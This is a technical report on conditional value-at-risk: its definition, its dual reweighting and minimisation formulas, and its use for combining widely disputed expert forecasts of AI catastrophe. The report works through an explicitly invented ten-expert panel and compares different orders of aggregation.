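# Conditional value-at-risk as pessimistic reweighting of disputed AI catastrophe probabilities

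## Disputed AI catastrophe forecasts and the measure called conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 20%. Banks and insurers, which often call it expected shortfall, use it to judge how much they could lose in those cases. CVaR also equals the expected loss after shifting probability toward the bad cases as far as a fixed limit allows. It might therefore be useful outside finance, for deciding how to act when experts cannot agree on the probability of a disaster.

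Artificial intelligence poses this problem in an extreme form. Some researchers think that AI will almost certainly end human life if development continues on its present course, and others see nothing to worry about. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development could average their forecasts, or it could plan around the most pessimistic forecast it finds credible. CVaR is a middle option. Whether there is a principled reason to use it depends on which probabilities the government shifts, how far, and on what grounds.

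### How far apart the forecasts are

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* that the median expert gave this a 2% probability by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. The median rises to 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert also gave a 62% probability to a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Some forecasters expected such disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

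People who work on AI risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety field estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. They were all attending a summit on existential risk, which someone who thinks the danger negligible has little reason to attend, so the median is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The range is more informative, because even among people who think the risk is worth working on, the highest estimate was nineteen times the lowest.

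The largest data set is older and comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The organisers randomly assigned several versions of the extinction question. The general version set no deadline and covered human extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reported that the 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0 to 70%.

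Only 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023, and researchers who were anxious about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. This result is more reassuring about the median than about the mean, which depends heavily on the highest answers.

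In autumn 2026, several prominent researchers publicly disagreed about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover during the following year closer to 10% than to 1% in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

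Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but complained that nobody who predicts extinction has carefully explained how such machines would kill everyone. Neither critic gave a probability in these pieces, so anyone who includes their views in a calculation has to supply one. By contrast, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists an earlier estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

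These figures answer different questions, so they are not directly comparable, and some of the apparent disagreement would vanish if everyone answered the same one. A takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count as a catastrophe in the 2023 survey but not in the Forecasting Research Institute's. A disaster that killed 15% of humanity, after which civilisation recovered, would count in the institute's survey but not in the 2023 one. The deadlines range from one year to no limit. The institute's 2% and 10% are also conditional on the pace of progress, so combining them into a single forecast would require estimating how likely each pace is.

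Much of the disagreement would remain even if all forecasters answered the same question, because the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey did so and still disagreed. Discussion hasn't done much to close the gap either. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and paid participants for persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the two groups were further apart on AI than on nuclear weapons or engineered disease, and that few people changed their minds. The format may be part of the reason, as one participant later doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complex questions.

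Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their estimates clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. According to Kauk, the models probably echo their training data, which includes published expert polls. If so, their estimates are mostly an average of the disputed human forecasts, and their agreement adds little evidence about who is right.

We have no long record of comparable cases to check any of these numbers against. Axios quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, as telling CNN that people who offer such estimates are making a wild guess. Economists use the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty about the probability itself. A fair coin toss has an uncertain outcome but no ambiguity, because the probability of heads is known.

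### Expected loss, value-at-risk and CVaR

A loss is a number that states how bad an outcome is, with larger numbers for worse outcomes. The unit could be money, lives or some broader index of harm. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and loss $L_i$, the expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability:

$$E[L] = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

A policy might have ten equally likely outcomes, six with no loss and four with losses of 10, 20, 40 and 90. The losses add up to 160, so the expected loss is 16.

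To look at the bad end of this distribution, a decision-maker first picks a tail level α between 0 and 1. The tail is the worst 1−α share of cases, so α = 0.8 picks out the worst 20%. The value-at-risk at level α is the smallest number x for which the probability of a loss of x or less is at least α. For α = 0.8 it is 20, because eight of the ten outcomes bring a loss of 20 or less.

CVaR at the same level is the average loss over the worst 20% of cases. Those are the outcomes with losses of 40 and 90, so CVaR is 65. If the worst loss were 490 instead of 90, value-at-risk would still be 20, but CVaR would rise to 265. Value-at-risk marks where the bad cases begin but doesn't measure how bad they become, which is the main reason to prefer CVaR when the concern is catastrophe.

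The worst share does not always contain a whole number of outcomes. At α = 0.85 it is the worst 15%, which takes in all of the worst outcome (10%) and half of the next (5%). CVaR is then (0.10 × 90 + 0.05 × 40) / 0.15, or about 73. A general formula covers every such case by averaging the value-at-risk over all levels $u$ from α up to 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

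At α = 0, the "worst share" includes every outcome, so CVaR equals the expected loss of 16. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the largest possible loss, 90. The tail level α therefore sets how pessimistic the measure is. The example with α = 0.8 shows the shift of probability toward bad cases in its simplest form, because each of the two worst outcomes has a probability of only one tenth but makes up half of the average.

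Calculating conditional value-at-risk this way requires one agreed set of probabilities. A bank can often estimate one from years of price data, but a government worried about AI gets a different set from each expert.

### A panel of ten forecasts

A small invented panel makes that situation concrete enough to calculate with. Ten experts give the following probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%.

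The ten experts on this panel are invented, and their answers imitate the 2023 survey. The panel's median is 5%, its mean is 16.3% and its population standard deviation is 23.0 percentage points, compared with 5%, 16.2% and 23.0 points in the survey. The panel leaves out the survey's few answers above 70%. It also simplifies reality in an important way, because all ten experts have the same event and the same deadline in mind.

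Each expert starts with a weight of one tenth, and the resulting average, 16.3%, is the pooled forecast. It is more than three times the median because two forecasts, 50% and 70%, contribute almost three quarters of the total. The other eight average 5.4%. The low forecasts hardly affect the pooled forecast. If the expert at 0.1% said one in a million instead, it would fall by a hundredth of a percentage point. Experts can spend a lot of time arguing over whether the risk is tiny or merely very small, but the answer makes almost no difference to the average, while whether the two highest forecasts are right makes a large one.

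### Why the choice of forecast can change the policy

Suppose that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 and that the government can either let AI development continue or restrict it. Continuing causes no loss unless the catastrophe happens. Restrictions cause a loss of 15 for certain, for example in medicines and growth, but halve the probability of catastrophe. If the probability without restrictions is $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ when development continues and $15 + 50p$ under restrictions. The loss of 15 and the halving are made up.

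| Forecast used | Probability without restrictions | Expected loss if development continues | Expected loss under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the panel | 5% | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| Pooled forecast | 16.3% | 16.3 | 23.2 |
| Highest forecast | 70% | 70.0 | 50.0 |

Allowing development and restricting it are equally good options when the probability of catastrophe is 30%. The pooled forecast is below 30%, so a government that relies on it lets development continue. The highest of the ten forecasts is above 30%, so a government that regards all ten as credible and adopts the most pessimistic one imposes restrictions.

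The two approaches sometimes agree. If the restrictions cost 5, the break-even probability would drop to 10%, and both approaches would favour restrictions. At a cost of 40 it would be 80%, and both would favour carrying on. With this panel, and with restrictions that halve the risk, the choice of forecast changes the decision only when the cost lies between about 8 and 35. The decision can therefore be easy even when experts disagree widely, so it makes sense to check whether it is before arguing about how to combine their forecasts.

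Within the contested range, each approach ignores something that seems relevant. If all ten experts on a second panel said 16.3%, their pooled forecast would be the same as the first panel's, so a government that goes by the average would treat the unanimous panel and the divided one alike. Many people feel that the division is itself a reason for caution, though whether that feeling is justified is a hard question. A government that plans around the highest forecast, by contrast, would not change its policy if the other nine experts all moved to zero, or all moved to 69%.

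If the government applies CVaR across the forecasts, it gives extra weight to the gloomier experts without letting the gloomiest one decide alone. The result depends on the tail level. Averaging the highest half of the panel's forecasts (α = 0.5) gives 31%, just enough to favor restrictions, while averaging the highest six (α = 0.4) gives 26.7%, so development continues.

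## How conditional value-at-risk becomes a worst-case reweighting

In the earlier example with ten equally likely outcomes, averaging the worst fifth was the same as multiplying the probabilities of the two worst outcomes by five and setting the other eight to zero. The multiplier, 1/(1−α), is the reweighting limit k. The same method works for any list of losses, except that one outcome may lie only partly in the tail and so get a smaller multiplier.

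### The reweighting and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and loss $L_i$. A pessimist may replace these probabilities with new ones, $q_i$, under two conditions: the new probabilities must add up to 1, and none may be more than k times the old one. CVaR is the highest expected loss that the pessimist can reach:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\max_{q}\ \sum_i q_i L_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0\le q_i\le k\,p_i \ \text{ and } \ \sum_i q_i=1$$

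Mathematicians call this the dual representation of CVaR. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, calls the set of probabilities available to the pessimist a risk envelope. If k = 1, the envelope contains only the original probabilities, so CVaR is the ordinary expected loss.

In an example with four outcomes, the losses are 0, 10, 50 and 100, with probabilities 0.80, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.01. The tail level is α = 0.9, so k = 10. The pessimist gives the worst outcome as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1.

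| Loss | Original probability | Limit (10 times the original) | New probability | New probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 0 | 0 |

The two worst outcomes each get their maximum allowed probability, for a total of 0.6. The loss of 10 gets the remaining 0.4, and the outcome with no loss gets none. CVaR is 39, about eight times the expected loss of 4.9.

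To prove the dual representation, we need to show that expected loss is highest when we assign as much probability as allowed to each outcome, starting with the worst, until the total reaches one. We also need to show that this expected loss equals the average loss over the tail.

Suppose the pessimist chose differently, and left some outcome $i$ below its limit while giving positive probability to a less harmful outcome $j$. Moving a small amount of probability ε from $j$ to $i$ would break neither condition, and it would raise the expected loss by $\varepsilon(L_i-L_j)$, which is positive. So the original choice could not have been the best one. At the maximum, an outcome gets positive probability only if every worse outcome has already reached its limit, which is what filling from the top produces. (Outcomes with equal losses can share their probability in any way, since this doesn't change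 the total.)

The tail average covers the worst 1−α share of cases, which contains all of the probability of the worst outcomes and, usually, part of the probability of one outcome at the boundary. To average over that share, we divide each of these probabilities by 1−α, which is the same as multiplying it by k. An outcome wholly inside the tail therefore has weight $k\,p_i$, an outcome wholly outside has weight zero, and the boundary outcome has the remaining weight. These weights are the pessimist's filled probabilities, so the two definitions of CVaR agree.

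In the example, the worst 10% of cases consists of the 1% with a loss of 100, the 5% with a loss of 50, and only 4 of the 14 percentage points with a loss of 10, the boundary outcome. Averaging all losses of 10 or more gives 24.5, which understates CVaR, while averaging only the losses above 10 gives 58.3, which overstates it. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) showed that CVaR generally lies between these two averages when losses are discrete, and described the correct procedure as splitting the "atom" of probability at the boundary. Losses in tables for AI policies will nearly always be discrete, because analysts write them as a short list of scenarios.

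### The minimisation formula

CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a single number, $t$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\ \Big\{\,t+k\,E\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

We can picture $t$ as an amount that the decision-maker sets aside in advance. This amount counts in full whatever happens, and each unit of loss beyond it counts $k$ times.

The formula follows from the dual representation in a few lines. Take any number $t$ and any probabilities $q_i$ in the pessimist's envelope. Since the $q_i$ add up to 1,

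$$\sum_i q_i L_i = t+\sum_i q_i(L_i-t)\ \le\ t+\sum_i q_i\max(L_i-t,0)\ \le\ t+k\sum_i p_i\max(L_i-t,0)$$

The first inequality holds because replacing negative terms with zero cannot lower a sum, and the second because no $q_i$ exceeds $k\,p_i$. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as CVaR for every $t$.

The two are equal when $t$ is the loss of the boundary outcome and the $q_i$ are the filled probabilities. Outcomes with smaller losses have $q_i=0$, so dropping their negative terms in the first step changes nothing. Outcomes with larger losses have $q_i=k\,p_i$, so the second step changes nothing either. The boundary outcome contributes zero throughout, because its loss equals $t$. Hence the minimum of the expression is exactly CVaR.

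The best $t$ is the value-at-risk. Raising $t$ by one small unit adds one unit to the total being minimized and removes k units multiplied by the probability that the loss exceeds $t$. The total therefore falls as long as that probability is above 1/k, which is 1−α. The decision-maker should stop at the lowest $t$ for which the loss stays at or below $t$ with probability at least α, which is the definition of value-at-risk.

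In the four-outcome example, the expression gives the following values:

| t | 10 × expected loss beyond t | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 29 | 39 |
| 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The total is linear between these points, so its minimum is 39, reached when $t$ is the value-at-risk, 10. Sometimes several values of $t$ give the minimum. In the ten-outcome example, the boundary of the worst fifth falls between the losses of 20 and 40, so any $t$ from 20 to 40 gives the same CVaR of 65. The value-at-risk is the lowest of these values, 20.

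Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the formula because it makes CVaR easy to minimise. An investor can search for the best portfolio and the best $t$ at the same time, without first finding each portfolio's tail. With a finite list of scenarios and losses that depend linearly on the portfolio, this search becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. A government choosing how much to spend on each of several safety measures could use the same method if their effects on losses were roughly linear.

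### Where the results come from

The idea of measuring risk by a worst-case expected loss is older than the formula for CVaR. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a reasonable measure of risk should have, and called measures that have them "coherent". They also proved, for finitely many outcomes, that each coherent measure is the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. The proof given earlier in this report does not depend on the four properties, which may or may not be good guides when the probabilities themselves are in dispute.

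Rockafellar writes that essentially no good example of a coherent measure with practical importance was available at that point. Artzner and colleagues had suggested worst conditional expectation, but analysts could calculate it only in very narrow circumstances. The minimisation formula first appeared in a 1999 manuscript by Rockafellar and Uryasev, *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, published in a journal in 2000. The manuscript covered only continuous losses, for which the boundary problem does not arise. Georg Pflug then proved that the formula also defines a coherent measure for losses with steps, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper explained what the formula measures in that case.

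Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, credit the dual representation of CVaR to the 1999 paper by Artzner and colleagues. According to Rockafellar, however, Artzner and colleagues supplied the general theorem, and he, Uryasev and Zabarankin first identified the particular set of probabilities that corresponds to CVaR in a 2002 paper.

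The formula for the limit depends on what α stands for, which varies between sources. Pariente and Indelman use α for the share of cases in the tail, so their limit is 1/α. Rockafellar's tutorial also prints 1/α, but there α is the tail level, as it is here, so the limit should be 1/(1−α). The case α = 0 confirms this, because CVaR is then the plain expected loss, which requires a limit of 1.

### Two outcomes and the ceiling at certainty

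Discussions of AI catastrophe often reduce the future to two outcomes. Either a catastrophe happens, with probability $p$ and loss $M$, or it does not, and the loss is zero. The pessimist then moves as much probability as possible to the catastrophe, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=M\times\min(kp,\,1)$$

The effective catastrophe probability is the smaller of $kp$ and 1. With $k = 10$, a 1% risk counts as 10%, a 4% risk counts as 40%, and any risk of 10% or more counts as certain.

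CVaR here is the average over the worst 10% of cases. Even a policy that cut the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 11% would leave CVaR unchanged, because the worst 10% of cases would all still be catastrophes. Yet a policy that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would lower the effective probability from 100% to 90%.

Because of the ceiling, a government that adopts CVaR out of caution can be less willing to restrict AI development than one that minimises expected loss. In the earlier policy example, where restrictions cost 15 and halve the risk, a government that minimises expected loss imposes them when the risk without restrictions is above 30%. A government that minimises CVaR with k = 10 compares $100\min(10p,1)$ with $15+100\min(5p,1)$. It imposes restrictions when the risk is between 3% and 17%, but not when it is higher. At 50%, for instance, a catastrophe counts as certain under either policy,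 so CVaR is 100 if development continues and 115 under restrictions.

Once $p$ reaches 1/k, the outcome without a catastrophe also drops out of the calculation, because its new probability is zero. Two policies could then differ greatly in the medicines or economic growth they bring if no catastrophe occurs, without this difference affecting their CVaRs.

The effective probability reaches 1 at $p=1/k$, so a lower k raises the probability at which this happens. With k = 2, cutting the risk from 50% to 11% lowers the effective probability from 100% to 22%. However, a lower k also increases the weight on low risks by less, so a 1% risk counts as 2% instead of the 10% it would count as with k = 10.

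Graded losses also make the ceiling less abrupt. Suppose a catastrophe's loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The table compares this case with the one in which every catastrophe has a loss of 100, again with k = 10.

| Probability of catastrophe | CVaR if every catastrophe has a loss of 100 | CVaR if losses range evenly from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 94.4 |
| 50% | 100 | 90.0 |
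| 11% | 100 | 54.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 25.0 |

When catastrophes make up half of all cases, the worst 10% of cases are the worst fifth of the catastrophes, with losses from 80 to 100, so CVaR, the average loss in those cases, is 90. When catastrophes make up 11% of cases, the worst 10% include nearly all of them, mild and severe, and CVaR falls to 54.5. Cutting the risk from 50% to 11% now lowers CVaR by 35.5. Cutting it from 90% to 50% still lowers CVaR by only 4.4, although it lowers the expected loss by 20.

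How much this helps depends on how the government measures loss. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked about disasters that kill 50 people as well as ones that kill a tenth of humanity. CVaR would stay sensitive to changes in the risk if the government assigned meaningfully different losses to these disasters and to extinction. If it counts extinction as 100 and every lesser disaster as almost nothing, there are in effect only two outcomes again, and the ceiling is almost as limiting as before.

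Even with graded losses, CVaR stops rising once k is large enough, provided the worst outcome has positive probability. In the four-outcome example, all of the probability can go to the loss of 100 when k is 100, so any higher k gives the same CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in 2002 that, with finitely many outcomes, CVaR equals the largest possible loss once the tail level is close enough to 1.

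### Dislike of bad outcomes or doubt about the probabilities

Shifting probability toward bad outcomes needs a justification beyond this mathematics. There are at least two possible reasons to do it, and both lead to the same formula.

One reading of the reweighting is that the decision-maker dislikes bad outcomes more than an average reflects. Someone offered a bet on a fair die may know all the probabilities exactly and still turn it down because the worst result would be ruinous. On this reading, the original $p_i$ are the decision-maker's beliefs, and the new $q_i$ are only weights that express how much each outcome matters.

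The decision-maker may instead doubt the probabilities. The $p_i$ are then a best guess, the true probabilities might be anything in the envelope, and the decision-maker prepares for the worst of them. Rockafellar's tutorial allows for this interpretation, saying that the original distribution may be "just a way to begin" and that reluctance to trust it completely could be a reason to consider alternatives.

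Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, separates risk aversion from uncertainty about the distribution. An agent that knows the distribution but is averse to risk maximises the benefit it can count on with a chosen probability, which is a version of value-at-risk. An agent that does not know the distribution can consider all the distributions that fit its limited data and choose the action whose lowest average benefit across them is highest. CVaR has the mathematical form of a worst case over distributions even when its user is certain of the distribution, so the form alone does not show whether the shift in probabilities reflects risk aversion or doubt about the distribution.

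The reason for choosing k affects whether it should change when information improves. If a government uses k = 10 because it doubts a forecast, and better evidence later shows that the forecast was reliable, it should lower k toward 1. If it chose k = 10 because it dislikes catastrophes, better evidence about their probability is no reason to change k.

Both reasons can apply at once, and the result is still a CVaR. Suppose the government first allows for doubt by considering every distribution $r$ with $r_i\le 5p_i$, then expresses its dislike of bad outcomes by applying CVaR with a limit of 2 to each of them. The new probabilities satisfy $q_i\le 2r_i\le 10p_i$. Conversely, for any distribution $q$ with $q_i\le 10p_i$ there is a suitable $r$. Each $r_i$ must lie between $q_i/2$ and $5p_i$, and since the lower bounds add up to a half and the upper bounds to 5, some choice in between adds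 up to 1. The highest CVaR over all these distributions is therefore ordinary CVaR with k = 10. Nobody could tell from the final number whether the limit of 10 came from doubt alone, dislike alone, or some pair of limits whose product is 10.

Doubt can also concern the shape of the loss distribution. *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) considers a decision-maker who knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the losses. The highest CVaR compatible with them is $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{k-1}$. The four-outcome example has a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of about 14.7, so with k = 10 the highest possible CVaR is 48.9, compared with 39 when the probabilities are known. Here k reflects the dislike of bad outcomes, and doubt about the distribution's shape adds 9.9 to the CVaR. A government that wants to distinguish these two reasons could report the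 figures separately.

If CVaR is supposed to express doubt, its envelope is a strange description of what someone might reasonably believe, because it sets an upper limit on each probability but no lower limit other than zero. In the four-outcome example, the harmless outcome has a probability of 80% in the original distribution and zero in the pessimist's. A government that reads this as doubt has to find it credible that an outcome it thought very likely cannot happen. The zero is less troubling if CVaR expresses dislike, since it then means only that the harmless outcome gets no weight in the decision.

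Outcomes that start with a probability of zero cause the opposite problem. They stay at zero however large k is, because $q_i$ can be at most $k\times 0$, whereas k = 10 raises a catastrophe probability of 0.1% to 1%. Someone who doubts a set of probabilities may have particular reason to doubt the zeros, since a scenario can be missing from the list because nobody thought of it. To protect against such a scenario, the government has to give it some probability before reweighting.

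## Deciding whether to reweight outcomes or experts

The reweighting described so far starts from a single set of probabilities, but a government may have ten experts' forecasts. It can reweight outcomes by pooling the forecasts and applying CVaR to the resulting loss distribution. Or it can reweight experts by calculating the expected loss under each expert's forecast and applying CVaR across the ten results, which shifts weight toward the more pessimistic experts.

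If the government pools the forecasts before reweighting, the result doesn't depend on how much the experts disagree. The divided panel and the unanimous one, whose ten experts all say 16.3%, have the same pooled forecast, so every figure calculated from it is also the same. A government that turned to CVaR because experts disagree, and then reweighted outcomes, would be no more cautious than if they had all said 16.3%. Reweighting experts does take their disagreement into account. It has no effect on the unanimous panel, because shifting weight between experts who agree doesn't change the average.

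### The panel under each method

A catastrophe again counts as a loss of 100, so a CVaR of 60 means that the government acts as if the probability of catastrophe were 60%. To reweight experts, it averages the highest 1/k of the forecasts. With k = 4, that is 2.5 forecasts, so it counts the 70% and 50% forecasts in full and the 20% forecast by half, which gives (70 + 50 + 10) / 2.5 = 52%. To reweight outcomes, it multiplies the pooled forecast by k, up to a ceiling of 100%.

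| k | Forecasts averaged | Reweighting experts | Reweighting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 2 | Highest five | 31% | 32.6% |
| 4 | Highest two and a half | 52% | 65.2% |
| 5 | Highest two | 60% | 81.6% |
| 10 | Highest one | 70% | 100% |

For the unanimous panel, reweighting experts would give 16.3% in every row, and reweighting outcomes would give the same figures as the last column.

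Below the ceiling, the gap between the two methods is k times what the forecasts left out of the average contribute to the pooled forecast. At k = 2, the five lowest forecasts are left out and contribute only 0.8 percentage points, so the methods nearly agree. At k = 5, the eight lowest are left out and contribute 4.3 points, so the methods differ by 21.6 points.

In the earlier policy example, restrictions cost 15 and halve the risk. With k = 2, a government that reweights experts narrowly favours restrictions when the panel is divided but lets development continue when it is unanimous, so the disagreement alone changes the policy. A government that reweights outcomes restricts in both cases, because its weighted loss is 32.6 without restrictions and 31.3 with them. With k = 12, it lets development continue, because the reweighted probability of catastrophe cannot exceed 1 and the loss is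 therefore 100 without restrictions and 113 with them. Reweighting experts on the divided panel still favours restrictions at k = 12, with a loss of 70 without them and 50 with them.

Reweighting experts never produces a probability above the highest forecast, but reweighting outcomes does so here once k exceeds about 4.3. At k = 5, the government acts on a probability of 81.6%, which is higher than any of the ten experts' forecasts. This seems like a defect if the aim is to respect expert opinion, but more reasonable if the government suspects that all ten are too optimistic, because shifting weight among them cannot protect against an error they share. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, treat the possibility that every available model is wrong as a separate problem and adjust for it separately.

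### Why reweighting experts never gives the higher figure

In every row of the table, reweighting experts gives a figure no higher than reweighting outcomes does. This holds for any panel and any list of losses. If expert $j$ has starting weight $w_j$ and gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_{ij}$, the pooled probability of outcome $i$ is $p_i=\sum_j w_j p_{ij}$.

Someone who reweights experts chooses new weights $v_j$ that add up to 1, with no $v_j$ above $k\,w_j$. These weights imply a new probability for each outcome:

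$$q_i=\sum_j v_j\,p_{ij}\ \le\ \sum_j k\,w_j\,p_{ij}\ =\ k\,p_i$$

The $q_i$ also add up to 1, so they meet both conditions for reweighting outcomes. Every permitted shift among experts is therefore also a permitted shift among outcomes. A pessimist reweighting outcomes can choose any of these shifts or a worse one if it exists, so reweighting outcomes gives a figure at least as high as reweighting experts.

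Some reweightings of outcomes can't be reproduced by reweighting experts. With k = 5, a pessimist can raise the probability of catastrophe from 16.3% to 81.6% by reweighting outcomes, but no mixture of the panel's forecasts exceeds 70%.

The two methods agree when every expert is certain. Suppose that 163 experts out of 1,000 say 100% and the rest say zero. The average is again 16.3%, and the gloomiest fifth of the experts includes all 163 who expect catastrophe and 37 who do not. Their average is 81.5%, also five times the pooled forecast. No panel with a 16.3% average could be more divided. Reweighting outcomes therefore raises the forecast of a unanimous panel by as much as reweighting experts raises that of the most divided one.

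### Two more orders of calculation

*A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Qian, Wang and Wen, 2015) covers the possibilities by applying one risk measure to the losses under each candidate distribution, then another to the results across the candidates. Reweighting experts means taking the expected loss under each expert's distribution, then CVaR across the experts. Taking the expected loss at both stages gives the ordinary expected loss under the pooled forecast.

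The government can also apply CVaR to each expert's forecast before combining the results. With k = 5, the ten effective probabilities are 0, 0.5, 5, 10, 25, 25, 50, 100, 100 and 100%. The government could then average them, which gives 41.6%, or take the highest, which gives 100%.

| Order of calculation (k = 5) | Question it answers | Divided panel | Unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, then apply CVaR (reweighting outcomes) | How bad is the worst fifth of cases if the pooled forecast is right? | 81.6% | 81.6% |
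| Apply CVaR across expected losses (reweighting experts) | What loss does the gloomiest fifth of experts expect, on average? | 60% | 16.3% |
| Average the experts' own CVaRs | How bad do experts, on average, think the worst fifth of cases is? | 41.6% | 81.6% |
| Take the highest of the experts' own CVaRs | How bad is the worst fifth of cases if the gloomiest expert is right? | 100% | 81.6% |

Averaging the experts' own CVaRs makes the government less cautious when the experts disagree, because each expert's reweighted probability is capped at 100%. Multiplying 50% and 70% by five would give 250% and 350%. Capping both at 100% removes 400 percentage points, which lowers the average across the ten experts by 40 points, from 81.6% to 41.6%.

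This applies beyond the panel. Van Oosten and Wang prove that the average of separate CVaRs never exceeds the CVaR of the pooled distribution, and that this average never rises when beliefs become more dispersed around the same mean. They point out that a bank allowed to calculate its capital requirement from this average would have an incentive to adopt widely scattered beliefs. A lobby opposed to AI restrictions could exploit the same weakness by nominating experts with extreme views in both directions.

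Liu, Wei and Ye (2026), however, defend the averaging method in *Weighted Generalized Risk Measure and Risk Quadrangle*. They average the risk figures of several financial analysts, with weights that can reflect each analyst's record, and argue that pooling the distributions first smooths out too much of the risk. This is hard to accept for CVaR, since pooling gives the higher figure whenever the two methods differ. Their framework also lets a government give more weight to the higher figures instead of using fixed weights. Reweighting experts is one way to do this if each expert's figure is an expected loss.

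### Losses of several sizes

For a single catastrophe and deadline, the gloomiest expert is the one who gives the highest probability. When losses vary in size, the answer can depend on how gloominess is measured. Suppose expert A sees a 10% chance of a loss of 100, and expert B a 50% chance of a loss of 40. With k = 5, A's own CVaR is 50 and B's is 40, so A looks gloomier. But A's expected loss is 10 and B's is 20, so reweighting experts moves weight toward B. A government worried mainly about extinction might unintentionally give more influence to the expert who worries about smaller disasters.

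The highest of the experts' separate CVaRs is also not always a safe upper bound, because a mixture of their distributions can have a higher CVaR. *Worst-Case Conditional Value-at-Risk with Application to Robust Portfolio Management* (Zhu and Fukushima, 2009) covers several kinds of uncertainty about the distribution, including mixture uncertainty, where the truth is a mixture of known distributions in unknown proportions. For A and B, the worst mixture gives A three quarters of the weight. This mixture has a 7.5% chance of a loss of 100 and a 12.5% chance of a loss of 40, which together fill the worst fifth of cases, so its CVaR is 62.5. An equal mixture has a CVaR of 55, which is also higher than either expert's own.

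Mao, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, combine the experts' forecasts into one cautious distribution before measuring its risk. In the simplest version, the probability that losses exceed any given amount is the highest that any expert gives. For A and B, the result is a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and a 40% chance of a loss of 40, with a CVaR of 70. Mao and colleagues show that this approach never gives a lower figure than the highest of the experts' separate figures, provided that the risk measure never gives a lower value for a worse distribution. A government can also use the combined distribution with other risk measures, but this approach joins the worst parts of both forecasts into a distribution that neither expert believes.

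For the panel of ten, the highest separate CVaR, the worst mixture and the cautious distribution all rely on the expert who estimates 70%, so each gives 100% when k = 5. The differences between the three matter only when the government distinguishes between kinds of disaster.

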